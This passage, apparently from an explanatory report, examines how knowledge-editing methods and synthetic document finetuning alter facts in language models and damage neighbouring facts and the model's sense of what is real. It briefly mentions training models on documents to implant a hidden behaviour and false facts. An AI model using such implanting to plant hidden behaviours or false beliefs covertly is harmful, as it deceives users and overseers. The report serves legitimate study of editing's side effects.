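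AlphaEdit kept 93% to 99% of neighbours and 92% to 99% of unrelated facts across the three main models. Its change depends on the subject named in the prompt, so it has little effect when the prompt names someone else. But Shi's measures don't cover other facts about the edited subject, where Takahashi and colleagues found most of ROME's damage, so AlphaEdit's high scores don't show that it would leave the rest of Veld's biography intact. Neither study tested namesakes, so the risk to facts about the violinist is only a prediction from how the methods work.

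### Does a wider reach cause more damage?

Some methods carry an edit further into related facts but do more damage elsewhere. When He and colleagues put a ROME edit into six layers, two-hop accuracy roughly doubled, but the model lost most of its specificity. Shi's results didn't follow this tradeoff. LRSD carried edits less far than plain fine-tuning and did much more damage elsewhere, while LEGIBLE carried them further and did less damage.

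LEGIBLE's advantage depends on a part of its training that holds other subjects in place. In an earlier version of the method, Shi tested the part that moves the bridge towards the new entity on its own:

| Training on Qwen2.5 7B | Questions requiring the new fact as a bridge | Neighbours kept |
|---|---|---|
| CaKE | 31% | 39% |
| Moving the bridge only | 63% | 32% |
| Moving the bridge and protecting three other subjects | 68% | 47% |

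Without protection, the edit spread well but damaged more neighbours than CaKE did. On Llama 3, it left only 8% of them intact. Protecting three subjects per edit improved results on tests that included none of the protected subjects, so the benefit extended to others.

Protecting more subjects helped further. In a smaller test, raising the number from three to 30 increased the share of neighbours kept from 64% to 80%. Accuracy didn't fall on questions that used the new fact as an intermediate step, but there were only 27 of these. A broader accuracy score fell from 77% to 71%.

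The evidence that reach and damage can be separated therefore comes from single edits to models with at most 14 billion weights, tested with short questions mostly about invented changes. LEGIBLE still lost about a third of the neighbours on Qwen2.5 7B, which would be a poor result if they were people with court records. For Veld, the editor could protect people convicted in other cases, and perhaps Jonas and the violinist, but Shi tested protection only for subjects of the same relation. People used for protection shouldn't also appear in the final test.

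### Many corrections in a row

Shi restored the original weights after each edit. But a company handling complaints would have to keep Veld's correction while adding the next person's, and small disturbances to other facts could then add up.

Ren and colleagues propose a geometric explanation. A model's hidden states vary a great deal along some directions and hardly at all along others. The relative effect of an edit along direction k is

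R = √n |c| / σ

where c is the shift that the edit causes, n is the number of sampled hidden states, and σ measures how much they vary in total, so that σ/√n is their usual size along that direction. Suppose this size is 10 along one direction and 0.05 along another. A shift of 0.1 is 1% of the usual size in the first case and 200% in the second. If a hundred edits all shift the states the same way, both figures grow a hundredfold.

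Larger relative changes correlated with worse locality for ROME (−0.91) and MEMIT (−0.73), but not for AlphaEdit (0.03). The theory may therefore describe how the older methods fail without explaining AlphaEdit's remaining problems.

In the experiments, ROME and MEND broke down as edits accumulated. On the small reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, ten ROME edits lowered average accuracy on mathematics by 2.7 points, and after 100 the model could solve almost nothing. With MEND, it scored zero after ten. AlphaEdit did little harm to mathematics even after 100 edits, but it did affect unrelated facts, which a test of mathematics alone would have missed. The unedited model's locality score was only 15.5%, and it fell to 13.5% after a single AlphaEdit change and to 8.0% after a long sequence.

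*Model Editing Harms General Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) attributed the damage to excessive changes to the weights, which add up over repeated edits, and introduced RECT, a method that limits them. In Ren and colleagues' tests, RECT also collapsed after 100 edits. *Lifelong Knowledge Editing requires Better Regularization* (Gupta, Prateepamornkul and colleagues, 2025) identified two causes: methods push the model's internal activations too far towards the new answer, and the edited matrices keep growing. Limiting both allowed locate-and-edit methods to make 10,000 edits. The 2026 work on sequential editing described earlier reached the same number by calculating the edits together.

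A company could therefore keep a list of all its corrections and recalculate them together from the original weights, instead of repeatedly editing an edited model. After each batch, it would need to retest its earlier corrections as well as the bystanders.

### When documents blur the line between real and invented

Training on documents can also cause a model to bring up the new fact where it doesn't belong. Slocum and colleagues limited this with a tag and ordinary web text. Højmark and Scheurer (2026), in *Practical learnings from synthetic document finetuning*, dropped the tag, and in some experiments the web text, because they wanted models to raise the implanted facts more often. Veld's editor wants the new fact to come up less often, so the test should include ordinary questions about auditing, Rotterdam and her research at the Calder Institute, and count how often the answers mention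 the theft.

SDF can also make a model worse at telling real things from invented ones. Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues call this reality drift in *Pre-training interventions, ex post facto* (2026). They asked models questions such as "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional?" and recorded the probability of the answer "real". The questions covered real things such as penicillin, well-known fictional things, and things the researchers had made up, such as tavoxidine. None of these was the subject of the training documents.

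On average, Qwen3-14B originally rated real things about 87 percentage points more likely to be real than made-up ones. Training on documents meant to give the model a hidden behaviour reduced the gap to 31 points and raised the probability it gave Harry Potter of being real from 1% to 55%. Training on documents about five false facts, which is closer to an ordinary edit, reduced the gap to 67 points. A model with this problem might accept that Anke Terlouw existed and invent findings for her.

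Ordinary ability tests may not reveal the damage. Sutradhar and Roger asked a smaller Qwen model the same kind of question and found that training on documents about a single fact weakened the distinction but barely changed scores on three standard benchmarks. Their method of supplying facts in the prompt preserved most of the distinction.

The tag helps here too. In Nutter and colleagues' hidden-behaviour experiments, it lowered the average probability assigned to made-up things being real from 59% to 28%, but it also weakened the behaviour the documents were meant to teach by about 13 points out of 100.

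Their own remedy, called grafting, starts from the base model, which is the version that exists before a company trains it to act as a chatbot. The researchers train that version on the documents, then add the resulting weight change to the finished chatbot. The results for false facts were:

| Qwen3-14B | Belief in the new facts | Gap between real and made-up |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 10% | 87 points |
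| Ordinary SDF | 93% | 67 points |
| Ordinary SDF, stopped earlier | 84% | 60 points |
| Grafting | 82% | 81 points |

Weaker belief doesn't explain grafting's advantage, because stopping ordinary SDF earlier, at about the same level of belief, didn't prevent the damage. As with LEGIBLE, changing the training reduced the damage and kept most of the intended effect. But grafting requires the base model's weights. These experiments also taught falsehoods or unusual behaviour, so they don't show whether accurate documents about Veld would cause as much drift.

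The documents can also harm a third person directly. Højmark and Scheurer once found 439,000 occurrences of the name "Sarah Chen" in their machine-written text. If documents about the theft kept giving an invented accomplice the same name, the model could learn to connect real people of that name with the crime. They reduced the repetition by listing names to avoid and supplying random ones. For a correction about a real crime, random names aren't safe either, because they may belong to real people. Veld's editor should search the documents for every personal name and remove any that isn't in the checked description of events.
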